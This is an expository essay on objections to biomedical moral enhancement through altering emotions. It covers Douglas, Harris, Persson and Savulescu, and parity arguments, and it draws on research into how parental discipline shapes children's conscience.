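# Objections to moral enhancement by altering emotions, and what they imply for upbringing, education and institutions

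## What is moral enhancement by altering emotions, and who objects to it?

Moral enhancement is the deliberate improvement of a person's motives or conduct. People have always attempted it, on themselves and their children, through moral education, religious practice, meditation, reading and argument. Since about 2008, philosophers have mostly used the term in a debate about newer tools, such as drugs, brain stimulation and perhaps one day genetic changes. These would act on the brain to make someone less aggressive, for example, or more sympathetic. Moral enhancement by these means is called biomedical moral enhancement or, by some writers, moral bioenhancement or neuroenhancement.

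A few candidate tools already exist, but none is a morality pill. In the handbook chapter *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017) mention the hormone oxytocin, which might increase trust and generosity, drugs that act on the brain chemical serotonin, which might reduce aggression, and drugs that lower sexual desire, which doctors already give to some convicted sex offenders. Researchers have also shifted people's judgements about fairness and harm by stimulating parts of the brain, but in settings so artificial that nobody can yet say what the results mean for ordinary life. The philosophical debate is well ahead of the pharmacology and relies largely on imagined cases.

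### Douglas's proposal

In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas set out to refute what he called the Bioconservative Thesis. It says that it would be wrong for people to enhance themselves by biomedical means, now or in the next hundred years or so, even if the technology worked and the law allowed it. Many of the usual arguments for the thesis concern harm to others. For example, someone who takes a drug to become cleverer may beat an unenhanced person to a job. Douglas pointed out that this complaint has little force against someone who takes a drug to have better motives, since other people tend to gain when someone's motives improve. Because the thesis is so general, one good counterexample would be enough to refute it, and Douglas proposed moral enhancement as that counterexample.

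Douglas defined moral enhancement as any change a person makes to herself that can reasonably be expected to leave her with morally better motives in future, "taken in sum", than she would otherwise have had. By motives he meant the mental or neural states that lead a person to act when nothing opposes them. "Taken in sum" means that the comparison is between whole sets of motives, so one motive may get worse if the rest more than make up for it. The definition requires only a reasonable expectation of improvement because otherwise nobody could tell in advance whether a given step would count. It allows any means, so honest self-examination can qualify as well as a pill. Douglas later widened the definition to cover better conduct as well as better motives.

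But moral philosophers disagree about which motives are better. Some prize correct moral reasoning, others prize emotions such as sympathy, and others want a mixture. The answer also varies with the person and the role. Love suits a parent but may not suit a judge, and more sympathy would improve a cold man but not one whom sympathy already overwhelms. Even empathy has well-known failings. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu point to evidence that people respond more strongly to one identified sufferer than to a larger anonymous group that would benefit more from the same help. Any proposal to strengthen a good emotion is therefore open to dispute even before anyone discusses drugs.

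Douglas avoided this disagreement by looking for emotions to weaken. He argued that some emotions are plainly bad motives, or interfere with good motives on every plausible account of what good motives are. He called these counter-moral emotions, and his two examples were a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. If someone weighing the claims of two people feels an aversion to the race of one of them, the aversion may bias her reasoning without her noticing, and it may also limit how much sympathy she can feel. A philosopher who puts reasoning first and one who puts sympathy first therefore both have cause to want less of it, and neither has to accept the other's theory.

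Whether an emotion is counter-moral depends on the person and the setting. Douglas notes that when one man attacks another in the street, the situation may require impulsive aggression from a bystander. He claims only that feeling less of some emotions would, in some circumstances, be a moral enhancement. He does not even commit himself to the view that weakening racial aversion would improve most people who have it.

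To argue from there that such enhancement can be permissible, Douglas imagined a man called Smith, who can take a pill that weakens some emotion. Without the pill, Smith will have at least some bad motives. The pill's only effects are the psychological changes needed to improve his motives and whatever follows from those changes. Smith is free to refuse it, and if he takes it, he does so for the best possible reasons. Douglas concluded that Smith would probably do nothing wrong in taking it. These conditions exclude side effects and coercion, which simplifies the case but limits the conclusions it supports. Douglas acknowledged that it might be permissible for Smith to take such a pill but wrong to develop it or let people sell it, because others could use the same technology to make themselves or their victims worse.

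### The Biased Judge

The Smith case is little more than a list of assumptions. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) gives a fuller one. James, a district court judge in a multi-ethnic area, grew up in a racist environment and is aware that emotional responses from his childhood still bias his moral and legal thinking. When the defendant is African-American, he is more inclined to advise the jury in a way that suggests a guilty verdict, or to recommend a harsher sentence. A drug that would help reduce this bias is available.

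James has other options besides the drug. He could look for false beliefs behind his reaction. Perhaps as a boy he half-absorbed the idea that black defendants are more dangerous than white ones on the same charge, and a frank colleague with the right figures could correct him. He could also try to become a better reasoner in general, through study or a drug that sharpened his thinking, in the hope of catching his own bad inferences in court. Or he could reduce the aversion itself. His beliefs about defendants and his skill at reasoning may then stay the same, while the feeling he gets when a black defendant stands up grows weaker.

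Dampening the aversion in this way is direct emotion modulation, which means changing an emotion by some means other than improving the person's reasoning or the accuracy of their beliefs. Douglas calls moral enhancement of this kind "noncognitive". The word can mislead, because James may think carefully before he takes the drug, and he may reason better afterwards, once the aversion no longer gets in his way. The change still counts as direct because better reasoning is not one of the steps by which the drug weakens the aversion.

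James already knows that his reactions are biased and where they came from, but he still has them. A reader who believes that such feelings fade once a person properly understands them will suspect that James has more thinking to do, and that the drug is a way to avoid it. Someone who is still afraid of flying after learning the accident statistics will probably find the drug a sensible idea. Much of the disagreement about whether direct emotion modulation could work depends on whether racial aversion fades with understanding, which is a question for psychologists at least as much as for philosophers.

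### The stronger case of Persson and Savulescu

Douglas's claim is about what some individuals may do to themselves. He did not think it had great practical importance, since perhaps few people would want to take such a drug. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make the much more ambitious claim that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement and should look for biomedical ways to achieve it.

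*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) summarises their reasons. For most of their history, human beings lived in small groups with simple tools that affected only their immediate surroundings, and their moral psychology is adapted to that life. Technology has since given a few states the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will acquire comparable power through biological weapons and other means. It is also easier to do great harm than great good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but most will never have the chance to save as many. The worst possibility is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. In a population of billions, a tiny malevolent fraction would be enough to cause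 it.

Persson and Savulescu would be content to rely on education and other cognitive means if these were enough. They doubt that they are, because being good takes more than knowing what is good. A person must also want to do it strongly enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism towards kin and hostility to outsiders. They suggest that this is why morals have improved so little compared with technology since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates. They would strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, which they believe have a biological basis. They admit that the techniques for doing so are not imminent and may come too late.

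In 2008 they had gone further and written that if safe moral enhancements were ever developed, there would be strong reasons to make their use obligatory. In *Moral Blindness*, the Manchester philosopher John Harris (2016) holds them to that claim. He accuses them of having since retreated from the goal of guaranteeing that people will not do terrible things, and of now aiming merely to improve people's motivation.

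Persson and Savulescu would therefore strengthen good dispositions across a whole population, possibly by compulsion, while Douglas would let a willing adult weaken a bad one. An objection can succeed against their programme without applying to James. For example, the objection that a government might force moral enhancement on people gives James no reason to forgo it himself.

### Harris's objection

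Harris is a surprising critic because he had been, according to Douglas, one of the most consistent and enthusiastic proponents of biomedical enhancement. He wrote in a later book, "I have no antipathy at all to moral enhancement per se". Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, quote this sentence as evidence that the two sides are closer than they once seemed.

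Harris sets out his position mainly in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He recommends raising children to know right from wrong, avoid hurting others and develop habits of respect, along with general education, wide reading and engagement with the world. He also approves of cognitive enhancement, including by high-tech methods, as long as it improves thinking in general rather than singling out "ethical" capacities. He credits education, public disapproval, the growth of knowledge and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the previous hundred years. He even accepts Douglas's official claim that feeling less of some emotions would sometimes be a moral enhancement, though he calls it "a very modest claim indeed".

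Harris opposes altering emotions directly. For him, being good means choosing, on the basis of evidence and argument, what is best all things considered, and having agreeable feelings is not enough. He would therefore accept James's efforts to correct his beliefs, or a drug that reduced James's prejudice by improving his thinking, but he would object to the drug that dampens the aversion without changing his thinking.

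Douglas sorts Harris's case against direct emotion modulation into three concerns, more tidily than Harris does but fairly. The first is that modulation would be ineffective. Racial aversion probably rests on false beliefs and reckless generalisation, unlike a brute reaction such as a fear of spiders, so the remedy is education and better reasoning. The second is that measures that made immoral conduct impossible would take away what Harris, borrowing from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, calls the freedom to fall, without which nobody could choose to be good. The third is that modulation could cause moral decline. The dispositions that lead people into wickedness are also ones that a moral life requires, so a blunt intervention might weaken both racial aversion and the aversion one ought to feel towards a torturer.

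Harris says he would welcome an intervention precise enough to do only good, but he doubts that one will ever exist.

Many other writers have objected. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles and found arguments about whether anyone could agree on what moral improvement is, whether the science is ready, whether the means of improvement matter in themselves, and how enhancement would affect freedom and identity. Owen Schaefer, whose work Earp, Douglas and Savulescu discuss, fears that direct moral enhancement would bypass conscious deliberation, and that a state that imposed it would suppress the disagreement moral progress depends on. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, introduce a new literature review by Ana Iltis and colleagues, who found no shared definition of moral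 enhancement and no consensus on when it is forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

Harris matters most here because his three concerns apply to any way of changing emotions without improving the thinking behind them, and drugs are only one such way. Douglas replied that people do this all the time by ordinary means, as when a man with a habit of infidelity avoids places where he is tempted, or when parents punish a small child for hurting others and reward sharing. If Harris's concerns are sound, they seem to count against these practices too, and an objection that condemns what is plainly acceptable must be wrong or too broad. Harris's own list of approved methods adds to the problem, because it includes instilling habits in children and public disapproval, and it is far from obvious that either works by making anyone's beliefs more accurate.

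## How does the comparison with familiar practices work as an argument?

Douglas gives a short general response to Harris, with two cases and a dilemma, before he takes up the three concerns one at a time. The response appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2013.

One case is a serial philanderer whose unwanted sexual desires repeatedly lead him to break his commitments and hurt the people close to him. He could try to improve by staying away from the places where those desires usually arise. He could also deter himself from going back, for instance by telling his friends that he has given up a certain bar, so that he will lose face if anyone sees him there. Neither step has to correct a mistake in his beliefs or reasoning. If he stays at home, he avoids the cues, so the desires do not arise. He may have thought hard before adopting this plan, but James, the biased judge, may also have thought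 hard before taking his drug, and the method is direct in both cases.

If the man has already tried every better way to become faithful, Douglas finds avoidance acceptable on the face of it, and few readers will disagree. Douglas does not claim that avoidance is the best way. Perhaps the man would do better to simply resist, or to change through reflection.

The announcement to friends is the weaker half of the example, because it works by giving the man a new reason to stay away, and Harris does not object to that. He worries about measures that make wrongdoing impossible, and he contrasts them with giving people "moral, legal and prudential reasons to refrain". Staying away from the bar is a better example, because it can work even if the man's reasons do not change.

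In the other case, someone believes he ought to care more about the global poor but cannot feel much sympathy for them. He sets up his television to flash disturbing images of poverty, too briefly to recognise consciously, and his sympathy grows. Douglas thinks this is plausibly a moral enhancement, "though not uncontroversially". He admits that some people might find it troubling, but doubts that it is wrong.

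Subliminal television is not a familiar practice, since almost nobody uses it, and Douglas offers no evidence that it would work. He includes it because it is much closer to the drug than avoidance is. Pugh (2017) points out in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* that avoidance merely keeps an emotion from arising, while the television changes what the viewer feels. The viewer is also unaware of the images, so he cannot weigh them as they act on him. Nearly everyone accepts avoidance, but it does not look much like taking a drug. The television does, but a reader who dislikes the drug will probably dislike the television too. Douglas needs a case that is both plainly acceptable and plainly similar to the drug. His best candidate is the discipline of small children, which he mentions later in the same article.

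### The dilemma

Douglas argues that Harris can respond to such cases in two ways. He can agree that some direct emotion modulation is permissible, but then he has shown only that it is sometimes wrong, unless he adds something substantive about when or how often. Or he can insist that it is always wrong, but then he has to explain why people should ignore their contrary judgement about the philanderer.

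Douglas then uses this result to assess Harris's concerns, asking whether each one supports any claim stronger than "sometimes impermissible". He concludes that the concern about ineffectiveness does not support even that claim, and that the concerns about freedom and moral decline support only that claim.

Harris probably never meant "always", given how much he concedes to Douglas. The summary of his paper is about which methods are reliable, not which are permissible. But other passages are more sweeping. He writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must", and calls the ability to do right worthless without the freedom to do wrong. On their own, these lines could cover anything that dependably keeps a person out of trouble. Douglas allows for this uncertainty and applies the dilemma to Harris only to the extent that Harris means to condemn direct modulation in general.

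Perhaps nobody, therefore, believes on reflection that all direct modulation is wrong. The claim is still worth refuting, because anyone who cites the sweeping passages as enough to condemn James's drug relies on a very similar claim.

### The argument, premise by premise

In full, the argument runs:

1. If the objection is correct, it is always wrong to improve oneself morally by direct emotion modulation.
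2. A philanderer who avoids tempting places improves himself morally by direct emotion modulation.
3. He does nothing wrong.
4. Therefore the objection is not correct, at least in a form that covers every case.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

Premise 1 must state a universal principle, because a single exception would not refute a claim about most cases. The principle must also concern a feature that the familiar practice shares. *The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* analyses a similar argument by the philosopher Allen Buchanan against the idea that changes to human biology are morally special. He uses coffee as one counterexample, since nobody objects to it although it changes the drinker's biology. Coffee would not work as a counterexample against Harris, who has no objection to drugs that sharpen thinking in general. The philanderer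 example would also fail against someone who objects only to drugs.

"Wrong" is also ambiguous here. An objector may mean only that direct modulation always involves some moral loss, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Surgery always wounds the patient, but a surgeon who removes an infected appendix does nothing wrong. The philanderer is not a counterexample to this objection, since he may suffer the loss and still be right to accept it. But James may also be right to accept it, so the objector now has to explain how large the loss is.

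Premise 2 needs a familiar practice that falls under the principle, and whether a practice does so is partly a matter of psychology. If the philanderer's avoidance worked by improving his reasoning, it would not be an example of direct modulation. Harris later replied roughly along these lines, arguing that such strategies involve cognitive mediation. The practice must also count as moral enhancement. If only better motives count, the philanderer is a doubtful case, because his desires may be as strong as ever and he just has fewer chances to act on them. He qualifies more easily if better conduct counts too.

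Premise 3 needs a judgement that the practice is acceptable, and that judgement must be more credible than whatever supports the objection. The fact that people do it is not enough, because people have accepted many practices that they later recognised as wrong, and someone who approves of avoidance without having thought about how it works has not yet considered the objection. Douglas also assumes that the man has exhausted all better methods, so the case shows only that direct modulation is acceptable as a last resort. An objector could accept this and still hold that people should try reasoning first. James might well meet this condition, since understanding his bias has not cured it.

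### Walker's companions in innocence

Some years before this exchange, the philosopher Mark Walker defended a much more radical proposal in a similar way in *Genetic Virtue* (2003). He wanted ethicists, psychologists and geneticists to look for genes that make it easier to acquire virtues such as truthfulness, justice and caring. Parents could then select embryos that carry those genes, or geneticists could add them. He assumed that it is permissible to use biotechnology to make people healthier, stronger and more intelligent, and asked only whether it is also permissible to use it to improve their morals.

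Walker calls an objection "indigenous" if it applies only to the use of biotechnology, and "non-indigenous" if it applies to any attempt to make people more virtuous, including by bringing them up well. He argues that there are no good indigenous objections. In his view, every complaint about the genetic programme has a counterpart about raising and teaching children. Since nobody treats the counterpart as a decisive reason to stop teaching children, the complaint shouldn't be decisive against the programme either. He calls this the "companions in innocence" argument.

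The comparison works well against one complaint, which is that a world without the programme would be morally better because people whose genes made virtue easy would deserve less praise for it. Walker imagines identical twins, Jill and Lil, adopted at birth into very different societies. Jill grows up among mostly vicious people who do little to teach her virtue, while Lil's family and society put enormous effort into teaching her. If the two turn out equally virtuous, Jill seems to deserve more praise, since she had more to overcome. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that parents should stop teaching virtue, so the fact that help makes virtue easier is a bad reason to withhold that help.

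Walker's claim is much broader than Douglas's and easier to refute. Douglas needs only one acceptable practice to refute a universal principle, whereas Walker needs a counterpart for every objection, so a single good objection without one would defeat him. He also needs each objection and its counterpart to carry about the same weight. Parents can teach the wrong values and geneticists can select for the wrong ones, but one mistake may be more serious or harder to correct than the other. Walker concedes that practical matters could count against the programme, such as its cost or discrimination against the people it produced.

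The two cases also need to be compared with different familiar practices. The philanderer makes a decision about himself, but an embryo decides nothing, so Walker cannot support his argument with cases of self-control. His argument depends entirely on the comparison with the upbringing of children, who do not choose how they are raised either.

### Levy's parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy starts from the extended mind thesis, which holds that a person's mental states can include things outside the skull. In the standard example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has a poor memory and writes in a notebook what other people would remember. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, then altering the tools people think with also alters their minds. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy concludes that interventions in the brain are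 not especially problematic just because they are internal.

*Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs 2017) quotes both versions of Levy's ethical parity principle from his book *Neuroethics*. According to the strong version, because the mind extends into the environment, changes to the external props people use for thinking are, other things being equal, "ethically on a par" with changes to the brain. According to the weak version, they are on a par only to the extent that our reasons for worrying about changes to the brain also apply to changes in the environment.

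The strong version has drawn most of the criticism. Heinrichs points out that it depends on the unstated premise that everything that contributes to the workings of a mind has the same moral value. He asks whether taking away Otto's notebook is on a par with destroying the part of his brain that lets him remember to use it. Danaher gives a reason to doubt this in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*. Someone who loses a phone can buy another, but someone who loses the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form long-term memories, may never form one again. DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, reject the strong version and substantially modify the weak one.

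The weak version is hard to dispute because it is close to a demand for consistency. If a reason counts against a drug, it should count against anything else it applies to. But this does not settle which reasons carry over. In an Oxford seminar, Levy later defended a bolder version, on which the moral status of an intervention in someone's mind depends on how it affects the agent and the means are irrelevant. Pugh similarly reads the principle as an instruction to ignore the nature of an intervention and consider only its costs and benefits, broadly construed.

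Douglas does not need such a strong claim. In a footnote, Pugh credits him with only the "spirit" of Levy's principle. Douglas's examples rely on the intuition that there is no morally significant difference between using avoidance or subliminal images and using a comparable drug. Someone can share that intuition and still believe that means sometimes matter in themselves. They might think, for example, that deceiving a person into virtue would be wrong even if it worked perfectly and had no bad effects.

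Douglas may not need even the intuition for the four-step argument above. The philanderer's conduct refutes the universal principle if it falls under that principle and is not wrong. The likeness between avoiding a bar and taking a drug matters only if one goes on to conclude that taking the drug is permissible. Pugh reads Douglas as drawing that conclusion, but in the general response itself, Douglas stops at the dilemma.

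### Three ways out for the objector

An objector can respond by condemning the familiar practice along with the drug, denying that the two are relevantly similar, or narrowing the principle behind the objection.

Some of these practices are easier to condemn than others. An objector can easily disapprove of the subliminal television, or of a case Pugh describes, in which a naval correctional unit for a time had pink holding cells after studies suggested that the colour made people less violent. It is much harder to blame a man for staying at home to avoid temptation, or parents for praising a toddler who shares. Harris in particular can hardly do so, since the methods he approves include socialisation and parental supervision. He describes these as "in human and animal use for millennia", and animals are not socialised by evidence and argument.

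Condemning the familiar practice can be rational, though. If the objection had very strong support and the practice had only custom behind it, we should abandon the practice. A radical critic of ordinary upbringing could accept everything Walker says about the parallel and conclude that both upbringing and moral enhancement are wrong.

Critics have more often denied the similarity. Reichlin, who argues that biomedical moral enhancement damages moral agency, quotes Walker and Levy as defenders of "moral parity principles" and rejects both. In his view, a good education leaves a person's emotional reactions in place and teaches her to judge which to follow and which to silence in each situation. A drug curtails some of those reactions, including ones she may later need.

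This is a real difference between a good education and a drug with lasting effects. It less clearly separates drugs from the practices Douglas had in mind. The philanderer who stays at home is not judging between his desires, although he keeps them all and could go back to the bar tomorrow. But a drug that wore off overnight would leave James's reactions just as intact. Reichlin has found a reason to prefer temporary changes to permanent ones, and some drugs would make only temporary changes. He also compares drugs with education in "its ideal and uncorrupted shape", a standard that much real upbringing would fail.

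A difference between biomedical enhancement and traditional methods must also be relevant to the objection it is meant to defend. Reichlin quotes the philosopher Alfred Archer, who observes that biomedical enhancement interferes with a person's body in a way that traditional methods do not. This difference is a good reason not to force drugs on people, but it is separate from Harris's worries about reasoning, the freedom to do wrong and the loss of useful emotions. It also gives James, who would take the pill willingly, little reason to refuse it.

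The remaining option is to drop "always" and say under what conditions direct modulation is wrong. Perhaps it is wrong when other people impose it, when its effects are permanent, or when better methods are still available. This option often builds on the denial of similarity, since an objector who names a difference between the bar and the pill can usually turn it into a condition. It is also the most promising option, provided that the condition has independent support. A condition supported only by the fact that it avoids condemning the philanderer would be ad hoc, and even a well-supported condition may not condemn James either.

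### A burden of explanation

Even if the objector has no good answer, it does not follow that James may take his drug. The argument removes one general reason for thinking that direct modulation is always wrong. A particular drug may still be wrong to take for other reasons, such as being dangerous or dulling feelings that a judge ought to have. The case of the philanderer who stays at home does not help us assess these risks, because he risks little by staying in.

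According to Pugh, opponents of these drugs must show that the drugs differ in a morally significant way from environmental influences that seem permissible. Otherwise, they must accept that either both are permissible or neither is.

The comparison could lead someone to reject both practices. Danaher notes that Levy uses parity both to make people readier to accept interventions in the brain and to make them more worried about manipulation of the environment. Someone who objects to deleting memories by brain surgery might come to object to deleting the information on someone's phone. Danaher thinks that drugs and implants, though usually viewed with more suspicion, may prove better than apps and devices that prompt people to behave well, because the apps and devices are more likely to bypass conscious moral understanding.

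The objector has the burden of proof because she made a general claim, but the burden can shift. If a defender of the drug claims that James may take it, he has to show that the drug resembles avoidance in whatever makes avoidance acceptable, and that its risks are tolerable. Critics can point out that people have been avoiding temptation for a very long time and know roughly how that turns out, while nobody has a comparable record for James's drug.

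Douglas answers the worry about risk by comparing moral enhancement with another familiar practice, medicine. Almost any medical treatment causes harm if doctors take it too far, and most treatments are imprecise enough to make some patients worse, perhaps especially in psychiatry. People take this as a reason to be cautious and to look for better treatments, not to give up medicine. The comparison shows that a risk of making things worse is not always a decisive objection, but it cannot show that the risk is worth taking with any given drug. Doctors and patients also have a fairly good idea of what counts as getting better, whereas moral philosophers do not have as good an idea of what counts as moral improvement.

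In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) try to go further. They examine Harris's objections to drugs that directly alter moral decision-making, and argue that many supposed objections to enhancement are really strong considerations in favour of it, "just in a different direction". For instance, if it would be bad for a drug to weaken a response that morality requires, then someone who has too little of that response may have reason to strengthen it. That would be a positive case for some drugs, but it needs premises that are not in the philanderer example.

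### Is "sometimes impermissible" a weak conclusion?

Douglas calls the claim that a practice is sometimes impermissible "rather weak", and taken literally it is. Even eating is sometimes impermissible, for example when the food belongs to someone hungrier. But most useful moral rules have exceptions without being weak. Lying is only sometimes wrong, since it is permissible to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Yet anyone who wants to lie needs a good reason, and most liars do not have one. "Sometimes wrong" is true of both eating and lying, but it leaves out whether the wrong cases are the rule or the exception, and whether anybody can tell them from the permissible ones in advance.

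Reichlin's position on biomedical moral enhancement allows exceptions but still rules out a great deal. He denies that such enhancement is inherently wrong, and he thinks it may be the least bad option for some highly aggressive psychopaths. But he would allow it only when the disorder is severe and there is no other reasonable prospect of a substantial change in behaviour, and James would not come close to qualifying.

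Douglas leaves room for a rule like this. His dilemma works against Harris only if Harris can say nothing substantive about when or how often direct modulation is wrong. Later in the article, Douglas considers whether attempts at direct modulation might typically make people worse, because they use it recklessly or to serve mistaken moral beliefs. He admits that this might justify generally discouraging or even prohibiting it. But he replies that Harris has not shown this, and that showing it would probably take a detailed historical study, which nobody has carried out. Such a prohibition could be reasonable even if it deprived James of a drug that would have done him good, since lawmakers cannot examine every judge.

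Harris also offers some guidance on when altering emotions is objectionable. Read narrowly, his worry about freedom concerns measures that make immoral conduct impossible. A principle against altering people's emotions to that extent would be substantial, but neither the philanderer nor James violates it. The philanderer can still walk into the bar, and James, whose drug would reduce a bias, would still be able to treat a defendant unfairly.

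How much "sometimes" concedes depends on the opponent. Douglas needs only one permissible case to refute the Bioconservative Thesis, so he can grant Harris any number of impermissible ones. Persson and Savulescu need far more permissible cases, because they want to change whole populations. A critic could seriously damage their programme by showing that direct modulation is usually wrong when a state imposes it, without finding any fault with the philanderer.

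## Do familiar practices change emotions without improving reasoning?

The comparison with familiar practices counts against Harris only if those practices modulate emotions directly. Harris challenged that premise in 2013 in "Ethics Is for Bad Guys!", a reply to Douglas whose title he reused for a chapter of his book *How to be good* (2016).

In Pugh's account of the reply, Harris accepts that similar methods deserve similar treatment, but he thinks Douglas's two examples differ from James's drug in a relevant way because they involve cognitive mediation. This means that the person's own understanding helps bring about the change. The philanderer follows a self-conscious plan, understands what leads to his lapses, and acts out of concern for the people he would hurt. The man with the subliminal television chose the images deliberately, for reasons he can recall at will.

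Pugh's first answer is that all of this could be true of someone who chooses to take a drug. James knows where his bias comes from and how the drug affects it, and he takes the drug because he wants to treat defendants fairly. Persson and Savulescu make a related claim, that effective biomedical enhancement requires moral reasoning. If a self-conscious plan is enough to make avoidance acceptable, it should be enough for James too.

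Pugh's other answer is that the mediation comes only from the person's decision to use the method, so it is absent when someone else makes that decision. Suppose the philanderer's friends agree to stop meeting at the bar and never tell him why. He meets fewer temptations and behaves better, but his understanding has contributed nothing. Pugh's own example is the pink holding cells, which were supposed to calm prisoners who had no say in the colour. He asks whether Harris would count the paint as cognitively mediated or as a violation of freedom. The paint may not do much, since Genschow and colleagues (2015), in *Does Baker-Miller Pink Reduce Aggression in Prison Detention Cells?*, tested the colour in a prison and found no calming effect. Pugh's question would still arise for any feature of a room that did calm prisoners.

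Harris could retreat to the view, which many people would share, that these methods are acceptable when people knowingly choose them and troubling when others impose them. That would be an objection only to imposing them, so James could still take his drug. It would also make disciplining small children harder to defend, since they don't choose it.

### Choosing a method and how the method works

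Douglas had anticipated Harris's reply by distinguishing the thinking that leads someone to adopt a method from how the method works. On his account, whether a method counts as direct depends only on how it works.

A simple way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the method would still work without the thinking. If the philanderer's usual bar closed for repairs, he would be just as safe from its temptations as if he had resolved to stay away. By contrast, a colleague's figures on reoffending could correct James's beliefs only if he understood them.

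Avoidance therefore seems to work without improving anyone's reasoning, but it only stops an emotion from arising and doesn't change the underlying disposition. Another of Douglas's examples, systematic desensitisation, does change the disposition. The psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe developed this treatment for phobias in the 1950s. The patient learns to relax, ranks frightening situations from mild to severe, and works up the list. Someone afraid of spiders might start with a drawing and end with a live spider in the room. Douglas argues that the fear can fade even if the patient still falsely believes that the spider is poisonous.

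Some clinical psychologists would describe the treatment differently. In *Maximizing Exposure Therapy*, Craske and colleagues (2014) argue that therapists should design exposure to contradict what the patient expects. For example, a woman who expects a spider to run up her arm watches it sit still and learns that her expectation was wrong. On this account, exposure looks much like correcting a false belief, which is the kind of remedy Harris recommends.

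But many people with a phobia would say before treatment that the spider is harmless, so exposure corrects an expectation they already reject. If such an expectation counts as a belief, James probably has one too, since part of him reacts as though black defendants were dangerous, even though he sincerely denies that they are. A drug that removed this reaction would then make his beliefs more accurate, and Harris would have to count it among the interventions he approves of.

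Harris's defender can still distinguish exposure from James's drug, because what the patient learns during exposure depends on how spiders behave. If the therapist's spiders bit people, her fear would grow, and reasonably so. A drug that dampened fear would have the same effect whether the spider was harmless or deadly. This is a better version of cognitive mediation than Harris's, because it concerns how the method works and would apply even to a patient whose family had pushed her into treatment. It doesn't help with the philanderer, though, because a man who stays at home gets no new evidence. Therapists usually think avoidance helps keep a phobia going, since the patient never finds out that the danger was imaginary.

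### How discipline works on small children

Harris's point about self-conscious plans cannot apply to a two-year-old, who has not adopted a strategy of moral self-improvement. If her parents' discipline is cognitively mediated, that must be because of its effect on her mind. Douglas thinks such discipline is probably direct modulation, but he offers no evidence about how it works. In a passage that Kahane and Savulescu quote, Harris and Sarah Chan name "education, parental and peer influence, and example and moral reasoning" as the most reliable moral enhancement technologies. This list leaves open how much of parental influence consists of moral reasoning.

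The psychologist Martin Hoffman divided parental discipline into three kinds. In power assertion, the parent uses force, threats or the loss of privileges. In love withdrawal, the parent turns cold or shows disappointment. In induction, the parent points out what the child's behaviour has done to someone else, for example by telling a girl that a boy is crying because she took his truck.

Hoffman and Saltzstein (1967), in *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development*, compared reports of parents' discipline with several signs of conscience in American seventh-graders, including how much guilt they wrote into the endings of stories about wrongdoing. Middle-class children tended to show a stronger conscience if their mothers used more induction, and a weaker one if their mothers relied on power assertion. There were few clear relationships among working-class children. This comparison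 cannot establish whether the discipline or the conscience came first, because a considerate child gives her parents more opportunity to explain things calmly.

The result seems to favour Harris, because a child who hears that she has made someone cry gains a true belief about the effects of what she did. But emotion plays a large part in Hoffman's explanation of why induction works. The parent's words draw the child's attention to the victim, whose distress then distresses her, and she feels guilty once she sees that she caused it. Krevans and Gibbs (1996), in *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline*, found support for this in early adolescents. Children whose parents used more induction were more empathic and more helpful, and their empathy accounted for the link between induction and helpfulness.

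Hoffman thought that most real discipline mixes the three kinds, and that a parent often needs some pressure to make a child stop and pay attention. She ignores the explanation if there is too little pressure, and is too frightened or angry to take it in if there is too much. A firm voice can therefore help her listen, but it doesn't teach her anything about the boy with the truck.

In *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (1997), Grazyna Kochanska followed children from toddlerhood to about age five and assessed their conscience partly by whether they kept to rules when no adult was watching. For fearful toddlers, gentle discipline that played down the mother's power predicted a stronger conscience later. For fearless toddlers, it made little difference, but a secure attachment to the mother and her responsiveness to them did predict conscience. Kochanska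 suggests that a mild reprimand makes a fearful child uneasy enough to learn from it, while a fearless child needs another motive, which a warm relationship can supply. Unease and affection are not reasons that a mother gives her child for being good, but both may make the child more willing to listen to such reasons.

This research is observational, so its results could partly reflect genes that parents and children share. Randomised trials of parenting programmes avoid that problem, but they measure disruptive behaviour rather than conscience. Leijten and colleagues (2019) combined 154 trials in *Meta-Analyses: Key Parenting Program Components for Disruptive Child Behavior*. They found that praise went with larger benefits, as did natural or logical consequences, such as putting away a toy that a child has thrown. Praising a child for sharing can work without any explanation of why sharing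 is good.

In *The Effects of Discipline Responses in Delaying Toddler Misbehavior Recurrences* (Larzelere and colleagues, 1996), mothers of two- and three-year-olds recorded each incident of misbehaviour and their response to it. The children went longer before misbehaving again when the mother had combined reasoning with punishment than when she had used either alone. The study was small and lacked random assignment, and the delay was only a matter of hours. It does not support harsh punishment. *Spanking and Child Outcomes* (Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor, 2016) analysed data on about 160,000 children and found that those whose parents spanked them had somewhat worse outcomes, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. This evidence is also mostly observational.

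None of this shows what share of good discipline is explanation. The share must grow with age, because an eighteen-month-old who bites can understand very little about why biting is wrong. At that age, parents mostly use distraction, praise and tone of voice, or carry the child away. Explanation can be much more effective with a four-year-old, and Hoffman's findings suggest that parents who neglect it make a mistake. Even then, part of its effect comes from the feelings it arouses.

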